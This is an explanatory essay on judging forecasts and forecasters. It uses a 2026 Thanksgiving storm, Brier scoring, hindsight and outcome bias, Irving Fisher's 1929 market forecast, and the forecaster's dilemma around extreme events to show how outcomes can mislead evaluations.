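# Judging Forecasters by Their Hits and Their Misses

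## Judging a forecast before and after the outcome is known

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened in order to judge the predictions and, often, the people who made them. Weather services do it routinely, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Economists, ecologists, climate scientists, futurists and technology commentators also make public predictions, but few of them keep a full record of how those predictions turned out. Readers mostly rely on a few predictions that they remember or that somebody has collected for them. They tend to infer good or bad judgement from whether those predictions came true, which can mislead them because luck also affects whether a prediction succeeds.

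People can also disagree about whether a forecast failed in the first place, even with the weather, where instruments record the result.

### The storm of Thanksgiving 2026

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, a coastal storm struck the eastern United States. Winds gusted to between 50 and 70 mph from North Carolina to Massachusetts, and Cape May, New Jersey, had its highest tide on record, according to ABC News' *Millions clean up after massive Thanksgiving storms flood streets, knock out power* (2026). Nearly a million customers lost power. Three days later, the forecaster Lanza wrote in *Editorial comment* (2026) that a number of people on the social network X were calling the storm a "bust", the usual word for a forecast that doesn't come true. Another weather writer, Gerard, had already written in *Thanksgiving East Coast storm knocks out power to nearly 1M customers* (2026) that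 the storm was "pretty much everything that it was advertised to be".

Part of the disagreement is about which forecast to check. Two days before the storm, Grasso (2026) reported in *NWS issues high wind, heavy rain warnings for Thanksgiving Day* that the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, expected gusts of up to 65 mph in parts of Long Island and New York City. A day later, Ledda (2026) reported in *Thanksgiving storm could bring coastal flooding, 60-mph wind gusts to Long Island* that the figure was "upward of 60 mph", especially along Long Island's South Shore. On the morning of the storm, Misdary (2026) told New Yorkers in *Fowl weather alert* that gusts could reach 60 mph.

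The other part is about where to look. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement* (2026), issued just before ten that night, lists the highest gust at each of several dozen stations, with the caution that not all the readings are official. Five of them are enough to produce four different verdicts:

| Station | Peak gust | At least 58 mph? | At least 60 mph? | At least 65 mph? |
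|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Guardia Airport | 66 mph | yes | yes | yes |
| Kennedy Airport | 60 mph | yes | yes | no |
| Islip Airport | 58 mph | yes | no | no |
| Central Park | 54 mph | no | no | no |
| Midtown Manhattan | 45 mph | no | no | no |

Someone in Midtown who had prepared for 60 mph winds could fairly feel that the forecast had missed, but the complaint would make little sense to someone in Stone Harbor, New Jersey, where 94.5 PST's *Thanksgiving Storm Totals* (2026) lists a gust of 81 mph. The judgment also depends on the forecast's wording. "Could reach 60" is compatible with almost any wind speed. If "up to 65 mph" means a ceiling, La Guardia's 66 mph gust refutes it, but if it means an estimate of the strongest gust in the city, it was off by 1 mph.

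### Hits, misses and the rule for deciding

A *hit* is a prediction that came true and a *miss* is one that did not, in both cases under a stated rule for deciding. Without the rule there is only an impression. *Resolution* is the decision, under that rule, that a prediction came true, failed or cannot be decided. (Meteorologists also use the word for something else, the ability of a set of forecasts to sort events into groups with different outcomes.)

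The agency does have a published threshold for the high wind warning that covered New York City that day. The National Weather Service's *Definitions for New York State* requires forecasters to expect sustained winds of at least 40 mph for an hour, or gusts of at least 58 mph, and/or widespread damage. An old rule for the agency's Eastern Region shows how one might grade such a warning afterwards. Under it the National Weather Service (2004) counted a hit when the event occurred in a warned zone while the warning was in force, and a false alarm when it did not. (The region's director withdrew the rule in 2007, in a memo by Gulezian (2007), in *Rescission of ERS 02-2004, High Wind Warning Verification in Eastern Region*.)

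Suppose a grader today applied something like it to New York's five boroughs, using only the gusts on that evening's list. Queens would be a hit because of the gusts listed at its two airports. Manhattan, Brooklyn, the Bronx and Staten Island would be four false alarms, since none had a listed gust above 54 mph. If the grader treated the city as a single zone, the same warning would be one hit and no false alarms. If fallen trees and power cuts counted as widespread damage, some of the four false alarms might become hits. The grader would also have to decide which power cuts to include, because the million homes and businesses that King (2026) counts in *Map Shows States Worst Hit by Power Outages* were spread across the whole country, and some lost power in a separate snowstorm around St. Louis.

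In a simpler example from Lanza, a forecaster predicts 6 to 12 inches of snow for a region, which then gets several totals of 4 to 6 inches and a couple of 8. Lanza thinks that nobody has the authority to call this a bust, and that what counts is the trust a forecaster earns over many forecasts. The point about trust seems right, but most of the dispute about the snow would disappear if the forecaster had said beforehand where to measure it and how much of the region had to reach 6 inches. The Tow Center's *Prediction*, a chapter written for journalists, compares a prediction to a bet, whose terms have to be unambiguous from the start. Few public predictions meet that standard, so whoever grades them later usually has to decide some of the terms after learning the outcome.

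### Before and after

*Ex ante* judgement assesses a forecast by the evidence and reasoning available when it was made, while *ex post* judgement assesses it by what happened afterwards. Both can be applied to a decision that the same storm forced on Macy's Thanksgiving Day Parade, which flies giant balloons through Manhattan. On the Wednesday evening, the organisers postponed the parade because of weather for the first time in its hundred years.

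Ledda gives the parade's wind limits for balloons as sustained winds above 23 mph *or* gusts of 34 mph. Reed (2026), in *Mamdani Didn't Set New York's Thanksgiving Parade Weather Rules*, gives them as sustained winds above 23 mph *with* gusts above 34 mph, and adds that the limits do not oblige anyone to postpone the parade. The difference did not matter on Wednesday, because a Weather Service meteorologist had told Ledda to expect winds of 30 mph, with gusts of 45 to 50 mph, across much of the city and Long Island by ten the next morning. That forecast was over the limits on either reading, so keeping the balloons on the ground was an easy decision given what was known beforehand.

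The case is slightly less clear once the outcome is known. Reed reports gusts of 33 to 39 mph around Central Park at parade time. If the rule says "or", the stronger gusts are enough to ground the balloons. If it says "with", we also need to know the sustained wind speed. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the conditions had vindicated the postponement, which is hard to dispute given the heavy rain and flooding. But the decision did not need vindicating, because postponing the parade on Wednesday evening would have been just as sensible if the wind had dropped to 15 mph overnight and the forecast had been a miss.

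### The forecast, the reasoning and the forecaster

Someone who says "they got it wrong" may be judging the forecast, the reasoning behind it or the forecaster. A single forecast is the easiest to judge, because that only requires comparing it with the observation and applying the rule. Judging the reasoning means asking what the forecaster knew, what they left out and whether the conclusion followed. None of that changes when the result comes in, though the result may prompt people to look again and find a mistake that was already there. Judging the forecaster means making a claim about their general reliability, which extends to forecasts nobody has checked yet.

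People easily slide from the first of these to the last. Lanza resists this, using the example of someone who posts a weather model's output showing widespread winds of 65 to 75 mph, without any explanation. If the winds turn out weaker, Lanza would say that the person explained the risk badly, not that their forecast was a bust. A minor objection is that most readers will take a posted map as a prediction. Still, the fault Lanza finds existed before the storm arrived, and would have existed even if the winds had reached 75 mph.

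The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), its instruction on checking forecasts against observations, bars managers from using verification scores as the criteria for rating an individual's forecasting, though they may treat a score as one sign of excellence or of a need to improve. The restriction exists because no two forecasters face the same series of problems. They differ in how many forecasts they issue, the local climate, the guidance available to them and how many rare events they encounter. These differences complicate comparisons even between colleagues in one agency who forecast the same kinds of things under the same definitions, so they must complicate comparisons between an economist and an ecologist even more.

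The instruction also uses a distinction that the meteorologist Allan Murphy drew in 1993 between three senses in which a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believed, *quality* is the match between the forecast and the weather, and *value* is the benefit to people who act on it. These can conflict. Where missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, the agency accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict it too often, so a long run of false alarms could come from someone who understands fog well. Conversely, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps hardly anyone.

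### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Many forecasts give only the likelihood of an event. The National Weather Service's *Hazardous Weather Outlooks, Watches, Warnings and Advisories*, which covers the New York area, lists forecaster confidence of around 30% for an outlook, issued up to seven days ahead, and around 50% for a watch, issued up to three days ahead. If those figures are accurate, the hazard should fail to occur after about half of all watches, so no single failure is evidence of a mistake.

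One can check a forecaster's whole set of forecasts for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen. The Tow Center illustrates poor calibration with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 285 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and who together made 82,361 predictions. When these experts gave something a 60% chance, it happened about 40% of the time.

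The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on each forecast. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not.

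So the same forecast looks more than five times as bad after a failure, although nothing about the forecast has changed. Over many forecasts this evens out. If events called 70% likely really do happen 70% of the time, the average is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. A forecaster who rounded all of them up to 100% would average 0.30, and one who retreated to 50% would average 0.25. This is general. When the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. Forecasters who want a good score therefore do best by stating the probability they believe, which is Murphy's consistency again. (An average can still hide a good deal about which events a forecaster got right.)

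Whether 0.21 is a good score depends on how hard the events were to predict, so evaluators compare the forecast with a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast. The usual baselines in meteorology are chance, persistence (things stay as they are now) and climatology (the long-run local average). *Skill* is the improvement over the baseline. The Weather Service gives the example of a place where gusts stay below 20 knots 80% of the time. Someone who predicts light winds there every day will be right 80% of the time, but has no skill and never warns anyone of a dangerous wind.

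The same Brier score can also reflect skill in one place and no effort in another. Where winds are light on 80% of days, stating an 80% chance of light winds every day gives an average score of 0.16. Where light and strong winds are equally common, stating 50% every day scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averaged 0.16 there would have cut the baseline's error by more than a third. Good calibration can also take no effort, since a forecaster who says 80% every day in the first location is perfectly calibrated.

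### Sound reasoning and right results

A forecast's reasoning can be sound or unsound and its result right or wrong, so there are four combinations. A homeowner hears a twenty-year-old boiler rattling and says it won't last the winter, and it fails by January. The reasoning was sound and the result was right. A commuter whose train has been on time on 58 of the last 60 mornings promises to be at work by nine, but is late because a tree falls across the line. The reasoning was just as sound, but the result was wrong. Someone bets on a horse because it has the same name as their daughter, and it wins. The reasoning was unsound, but the result was right. A driver ignores the fuel light for forty miles because the car has always got home before, and runs out of fuel on the motorway. The reasoning was unsound and the result was wrong.

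Anyone who hears only how these stories ended will group the commuter with the driver and the homeowner with the gambler. Asking for each person's reasons works better, if the person gave any at the time and has not improved them since. Looking at more cases also works better, because the commuter will be right on most mornings and the gambler will not keep winning.

Public predictions often come with little or no reasoning, so a reader usually has to judge the forecaster by hits and misses. How those cases came to the reader's attention greatly affects what the reader can conclude. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the cases examined are not a fair sample of all the cases. Events can cause one, since people tend to go back to old forecasts after something dramatic has happened. The person who compiles the list can also cause one, by choosing predictions because they failed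 or because they succeeded. Both are forms of *selecting on the outcome*, which means choosing which forecasts to examine by what later happened. A *complete record* instead contains all the predictions a person made within a defined body of work, or a fair sample of them, including those that nobody can resolve. An *audit* is an attempt to collect and grade a forecaster's predictions by a stated method.

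## When a reasonable forecast turns out wrong

The commuter who was late because a tree fell on the line had made a false prediction for good reasons, and hardly anyone would hold it against them. People are less forgiving of economists and generals. The argument for treating them all alike is short:

1. A forecast, considered as a piece of judgement, is a claim about what the evidence available at the time supports.
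2. The judgement is faulty if the claim and the evidence don't match, for instance because the forecaster overlooked something or was more confident than the evidence allowed.
3. The outcome was not part of that evidence.
4. So the outcome alone does not show that the judgement was faulty.

The opening premise is the easiest to dispute. "It will rain tomorrow" looks like a claim about tomorrow, and if tomorrow is dry, the claim is false. The argument is compatible with this, but it makes only the forecaster's grounds a matter of judgement.

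The information available to a forecaster should include whatever a careful person making the same forecast would have looked up. That excludes secret memos and statistics published after the forecast. If only what the forecaster had actually read counted as available, laziness would excuse a bad forecast.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, consider information that arrives after a decision irrelevant to the decision's quality. But they add that an outsider can infer from the outcome something about what the decision-maker knew. If all you know about a space-shuttle launch is that it ended in an accident, it's reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. Outcomes can also improve the next decision. Someone drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition learns from each card what to expect of later ones, but would learn nothing if they knew the deck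 was ordinary and put each card back. The result of a forecast therefore helps you judge that forecast only if you don't already know everything relevant that the forecaster knew.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know that something happened, to think it was more predictable than it really was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of unfamiliar events, with four possible outcomes for each. One description concerned the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others read the same text with an extra sentence announcing one of the four outcomes as the real one, which for three groups out of four was untrue. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the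 light of the description. These are the averages from one run, with 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who had read an ending thought it more likely than students who had read none did. This held for all 24 endings that Fischhoff tried across six such runs, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Announcing an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

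The ending also affected which facts students thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In another run, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 among those who had read no ending and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Readers who learn that the British won might be right to rate that ending as more likely, because the news could teach them something about colonial wars. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who hadn't known it. When another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who had read no ending, the gap was 8.7 points. A critic who says "anyone could have seen it coming" is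 also guessing what people would have thought without knowing the ending.

Attempts to repeat the experiment with the 80 students have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The research network FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, in its entry on Fischhoff's experiments. This may be the same project as Seda and colleagues', because both studies looked at depressive symptoms and FORRT's summaries of them are very similar.

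These failures should lower confidence in the size of the effect in this task more than in the bias itself. The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

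### Outcome bias

Someone who avoids hindsight bias completely can still judge unfairly because of *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when you know the odds that the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey isolated this bias by stating the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was a success than when it was a failure.

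Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online and found a larger gap than the original study had. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Each person saw only one ending. The students in the original study saw both, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the gap. The replication also used only one scenario, which may have contributed to the difference between the studies.

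Another result from the replication suggests that the four-step argument isn't common sense. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 participants leaned towards no, and they too rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the rest thought that outcomes *should* count. They may have suspected that the decision-maker knew more than the description included, in which case they were partly justified. Or many people may not accept that a decision should be judged separately from its result.

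Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where it is harder to imagine that the person choosing had hidden knowledge. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even rated the choice to take the $200 lower if they learned that he would have won the $300.

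In the experiment closest to trusting a forecaster, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other, a "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck, won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a mistake, because the first red card suggested that the mystery deck had plenty of them. In another version, the classmate lost with the mystery deck, sensibly switched, and lost again. Thirteen students became more willing to let the winner choose for them in future, and one became less willing. Three became more willing to let the loser choose, and 12 became less willing. So most of the students who changed their minds either gained trust in the classmate who had chosen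 badly or lost trust in the one who had chosen well.

All these experiments concern decisions. A forecaster also has to estimate the odds, so their results carry somewhat more information than the roulette player's.

### Irving Fisher and the crash of 1929

Irving Fisher of Yale was one of the best-known economists in the United States when he told purchasing agents at a dinner in New York, on 15 October 1929, that stock prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The Dow Jones index of leading shares was at about 350. Two weeks later it was more than 100 points lower, and by July 1932 it was 89% below its peak. Collections of bad predictions have regularly included the remark ever since.

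In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988) tested part of the charge that Fisher ignored the evidence. They asked whether anyone could have forecast the Depression, and how soon after the crash forecasters should have realised how severe the downturn would be. They used statistical analysis to check whether the predictions made by Fisher and a rival, the Harvard Economic Service, during 1929 and the early 1930s fitted the data that the Harvard and Yale forecasters had themselves assembled, along with modern historical data. Both forecasters had been systematically too optimistic, but Dominguez and colleagues found nothing in the data to show that the optimism was unwarranted.

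This is better evidence than a historian's impression of whether the signs were there. The test was also biased against Fisher, because Dominguez and colleagues had better methods than anyone had in 1929, had extra data, and knew what they were looking for. If they still couldn't find the warning, it's hard to blame Fisher for missing it.

Ritschl and Woitek found something like a warning in indicators of house building and investment in equipment. In *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?*, they forecast American output with a model that they updated as new information came in. Those indicators had a lot of predictive power, while the money supply and the central bank's discount rate had little. This is a fair point against Fisher, whose economics gave money and the price level a central place, but it is weaker as proof that a competent forecaster would have seen the Depression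 coming. Economists who choose their indicators decades later know that a depression followed, and Fischhoff's students show how much easier it is to pick out the relevant facts when you know the outcome.

A bigger problem for Fisher's defenders is that Dominguez and colleagues asked about the Depression, while his famous sentence was about share prices. A forecaster could reasonably expect no depression and still be wrong to dismiss the risk of a crash on the evidence available. Fisher had expressly ruled out a crash. The investment adviser Roger Babson warned in September that the Dow would fall 60 to 80 points, and Fisher replied at the October dinner that he did not expect a break of 50 or 60 points "soon, if ever". He also expected the market to be "a good deal higher" within a few months.

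Those statements were too confident on the day he made them. The Dow had lost nearly half its value between 1906 and 1907 and again between 1919 and 1921, as any economist of Fisher's age would remember. A person who knew this and thought that shares were fairly priced could still say that a fall was unlikely in the next year, but not that the plateau looked permanent. The fault would have been there even if prices had risen until Christmas. (How much one confident miss should count against a forecaster is a further matter.)

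Fisher may have been right that shares were not overpriced. The economists Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott argued this in 2004, in *The 1929 Stock Market: Irving Fisher Was Right*, after estimating what American companies' capital was worth. If they are correct, that part of Fisher's reasoning was sound, but share prices can fall a long way even from a sensible level. There is little doubt that he was sincere, since he had bought shares with borrowed money and lost a fortune. In Murphy's terms, the forecast was consistent with what he believed, although his investments also gave him a strong reason to want to believe it.

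Fisher's optimism after the crash is a different case because by November he knew how his October forecast had turned out. In early 1930 he published a book, *The Stock Market Crash — and After*, which maintained that the rise in share prices had been largely justified and that the immediate outlook was bright. The finding by Dominguez and colleagues still supports him on the economy, since it also covers the period after the crash. His optimism also had some support from the market, where the Dow had regained about half of its losses by April 1930. But he had just seen a fall twice as large as the one he had dismissed, and that should have made him less sure of his method. By 1933 he had changed his mind about a good deal and published a theory in which heavy debts and falling prices turn a downturn into a depression.

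The popular verdict on Fisher is roughly half right. He had reasonable grounds for optimism about the economy, but the evidence did not support his confidence about shares, and he was slow to reconsider it.

### "It was reasonable at the time"

The main objection to judging forecasts by the evidence available at the time is that any forecaster who was wrong can claim the evidence supported the forecast. Critics can rarely disprove this, because much of the evidence was in the forecaster's head. Memory makes the problem worse. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Forecasters who defend themselves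 from memory may therefore misreport their forecasts without meaning to.

Tetlock collected such defences from the experts in the political forecasting study described earlier and set them out in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each defence is sometimes true, but experts whose predictions had failed were more likely to use them than experts whose predictions had succeeded. This is suspicious because luck helps some forecasts and spoils others, so one would expect to hear "I was nearly wrong" about as often as "I was nearly right".

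Whether being nearly right excuses a forecaster depends on the confidence they stated in advance. Some experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that hardliners had attempted a coup in August 1991 and might have succeeded. Some who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. A result that close shows that the other outcome was a real possibility, which is a good defence for someone who had put the chance at 50%. It is a weak defence for someone who had said 95%, because even if the two outcomes were equally likely, 95% was far too high.

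A forecaster may defend a miss by saying that he was **right but early**, meaning that the event is still coming and only the date was wrong. Babson's warnings show why the date matters. When he predicted a crash in September 1929, he said he was repeating his warnings of the previous two years. The Dow had roughly doubled since the first of those warnings, and even its lowest close that November only brought it back to about where it had started. An investor who sold in 1927 would have gained little from the crash itself, though a great deal from the slump that followed. Babson did show that a crash was a respectable thing to expect, but his warnings don't prove that Fisher should have known better, because "sooner or later" is compatible with almost any course of events. The defence is sound if the forecaster gave a range of dates and just missed it, or described a mechanism that observers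 can see working more slowly than expected, but without either, no result could count against the forecast.

An expert who overestimated the strength of the Soviet Union might say that underestimating it would have been worse. An airport forecaster who predicts fog too often reasons the same way. This is a good reason to take precautions, but not to state a higher probability. A forecaster can say "I think there's a 30% chance of an attack, and that's enough to prepare for one", and nobody should complain if no attack comes. Someone who said 90%, and explains years later that it was better to be safe, is replacing the original claim with a different one. The test is whether the forecaster said beforehand that one mistake would be worse than the other.

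Tetlock's experts also said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, or that its conditions had never been met. This is fair if the forecaster stated the conditions in advance, but an excuse if they added them afterwards. Climate projections do state their conditions, so people can assess them separately from the emissions they assumed. Other experts argued that an unlikely event had simply happened, or that politics is too unpredictable to forecast. An event with a 10% chance will sometimes happen, but it takes more than one forecast to check whether 10% was right. The claim that politics is unpredictable is harder to accept from someone who had been making confident political forecasts, since it would have been an equally good reason not to make them.

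In all these cases, evidence that existed before the outcome separates a sound defence from an excuse. Stated confidence shows how much the forecaster was claiming. Stated reasons show whether the forecaster had considered what went wrong, and whether they had ignored facts that were easy to find. Rivals' forecasts show what others made of similar evidence. The Harvard service shared Fisher's optimism, which is some reason to think that a competent forecaster could hold it in 1929, but rivals can also share a bad habit. A check against the data, like the one Dominguez and colleagues made, is better evidence where one is possible.

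Forecasters often give no reasons, dates or probabilities, so there is nothing to check. Baron and Hershey accept that, without better evidence, it is fair to judge by results, especially where people have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Forecasters have little ground to object to this unless they left a record of what they knew. Fisher, to his credit, named a size of fall that he did not expect, said roughly when he expected prices to be higher, and published his reasons, so it is possible to say which parts of his forecast were reasonable.

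## Judging forecasters only after dramatic events

In 1607 the Welsh poet John Owen published a Latin epigram about two men. Ancus acts on bad advice, things turn out well, and people call him wise. Cato takes sensible precautions, things turn out badly, and "Cato himself, in popular opinion, will be foolish". Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) quote the epigram at the head of *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a statistical paper about a related problem. People who compare forecasts with outcomes only after extreme events can reach the wrong verdict, even if they make the comparison fairly and avoid outcome bias. Under that practice, a forecaster who always predicts calamity can beat one who makes the best possible use of the evidence. Forecasters then face the *forecaster's dilemma*, a choice between being accurate and looking good when people are paying attention.

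### A simulation in which the worst forecaster wins

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with invented data, so that they know what the best possible forecast is. Each outcome, $Y$, is the sum of two parts. One part, $\mu$, is knowable in advance, and varies from case to case around zero with a variance of 1/3. The other is luck, which nobody can foresee, and has a variance of 2/3. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

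$$\mu \sim N\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad Y \mid \mu \sim N\left(\mu, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The variances add up to 1, so most outcomes lie between −2 and 2, and about one in twenty is above 1.64. Three forecasters predict each outcome. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts exactly that. The "unconditional" forecaster knows nothing about the individual case and always predicts the long-run average, zero. The extremist knows $\mu$ as well, but always adds 2.5 to it. These are their mean squared errors (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) over 10,000 cases:

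| Forecaster | All cases | Outcomes above 1.64 only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the largest error over all cases, ten times that of the perfect forecaster, but ranks first on the top 5% of outcomes.

The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06. The knowable part accounts for a third of the variance, so on average it also accounts for a third of any given outcome, which here is about 0.69, and the rest is luck. The perfect forecaster's predictions for these cases therefore average 0.69, about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average 3.19, about 1.1 too high. The extremist's predictions are closer even though the extremist foresaw nothing that the perfect forecaster missed.

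The extremist's prediction is closer to the outcome than the perfect one whenever luck adds more than 1.25, half the 2.5 gap between the two predictions. This happens in about 6% of all cases, but in about 58% of the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes. In most of those top cases luck raised the outcome, and the extremist's error happens to be in the same direction.

The effect depends on how much luck influences outcomes. An extremist who adds 2.5 to each forecast scores better on the top 5% of outcomes only if luck accounts for more than about 60% of the variance, though someone who exaggerates less can benefit with less luck. Tides involve so little luck that nobody could gain much by exaggerating forecasts of them. Lerch and colleagues suggest that economic and earthquake forecasts are more vulnerable because so little about either is predictable.

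### Starting from the forecast

The remedy is to group the cases by what the forecasters predicted. When the perfect forecaster predicts about 1, the outcomes average 1. When the extremist predicts about 3, the outcomes average only 0.5, so the exaggeration is obvious. Grouping by outcome makes even the perfect forecaster look biased. When the outcome is about 2, the perfect forecasts average 0.67, and a critic could truthfully complain that this forecaster underestimates large outcomes.

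Forecasters issue the weather watches described earlier when they are about 50% confident. Evaluating those forecasters means checking what happened on every day with a watch. If we only checked whether there had been a watch before each bad storm, a forecaster who issued one every day would look perfect.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. A model that allowed the economy's behaviour and volatility to change over time scored best over all the quarters. On the tenth or so of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility scored better, although the two were almost level on one of the two scores for forecasts one quarter ahead. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation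 better four quarters ahead than one, which is hard to believe. Discarding nine-tenths of the record also leaves only about ten quarters for each of these comparisons, so chance may explain part of the result.

People who care mainly about extremes can still use every case if the forecasts are probabilities. One type of *weighted scoring rule* scores the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcome passing various high thresholds, whether or not the outcome passed them. This amounts to adding up Brier scores for the thresholds that matter, so false alarms count against the forecaster. In the simulation, the extremist scored 0.575 on such a rule and the perfect forecaster 0.018, where lower is better. Multiplying ordinary scores by the importance of what happened doesn't work, because forecasters could improve their expected scores by exaggerating the chance of important events.

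### Economists who called the unexpected

Real forecasters don't add 2.5 to everything, but Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that something similar happens. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single sign predict them often, and therefore get more of them right. Fang worries that "a procession of cranks" could win prizes for the forecaster of the year, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

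FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes how Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 in the Wall Street Journal's survey, which asks about 50 economists to predict inflation, unemployment and similar figures. They called a value extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction, then compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with that economist's average error over all the forecasts. The correlation was 0.53, so economists who predicted more of the extremes tended to have larger errors overall. In an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six in all, was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

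Denrell's other example is Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited an intuition he developed after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A reviewer on the investing site Daily Speculations, which is also where the 0.53 figure appears, objects that three years is a short period and that the measure produces the result almost automatically, because people who make many extreme predictions will have more extreme hits and larger errors. This is largely right, but it supports the practical lesson, because someone who counts only hits will tend to pick people who make many extreme predictions. Still, the result was not inevitable. Economists who could really see extremes coming would have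 had many extreme hits and small average errors, and enough of them would have made the correlation negative.

The objection is stronger against Denrell's broader claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all". An economist who made three bold predictions in three years and got two right would deserve some notice, and a correlation across about fifty people can't rule out that one of them had such a record. To find out, one would need to know what proportion of each economist's bold predictions came true.

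### The economists celebrated after 2008

After the financial crisis of 2008, the press applied the same test to economists, using a single event. Lerch and colleagues list some of the headlines, including "Dr. Doom" in the New York Times in 2008, about the economist Nouriel Roubini, and "He told us so" in the Guardian in 2009. By 2010, a Bloomberg headline reported that experts who had predicted the crisis now saw a recovery. It presented one success as a reason to trust the same people about something else, even though, with so many economists making predictions, somebody was likely to be right by chance.

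Roubini has a better claim to credit than the one in the headlines. FT Alphaville went back to his 2006 speech at the International Monetary Fund and found its arguments cogent, particularly the argument that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. His audience would have learned something about those connections even if the recession had been mild. This ex ante judgement is stronger evidence in his favour than the fact that the crisis came, but it doesn't show how good his other forecasts were.

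In October 2010 Roubini put the risk that the United States would fall back into recession at 40%, an example of what FT Alphaville calls the "40 Per Cent Rule". Under this tongue-in-cheek rule, 40% is high enough to earn credit if the event happens and low enough to avoid blame if it doesn't. The recession didn't come, but we can learn very little from that about whether 40% was right.

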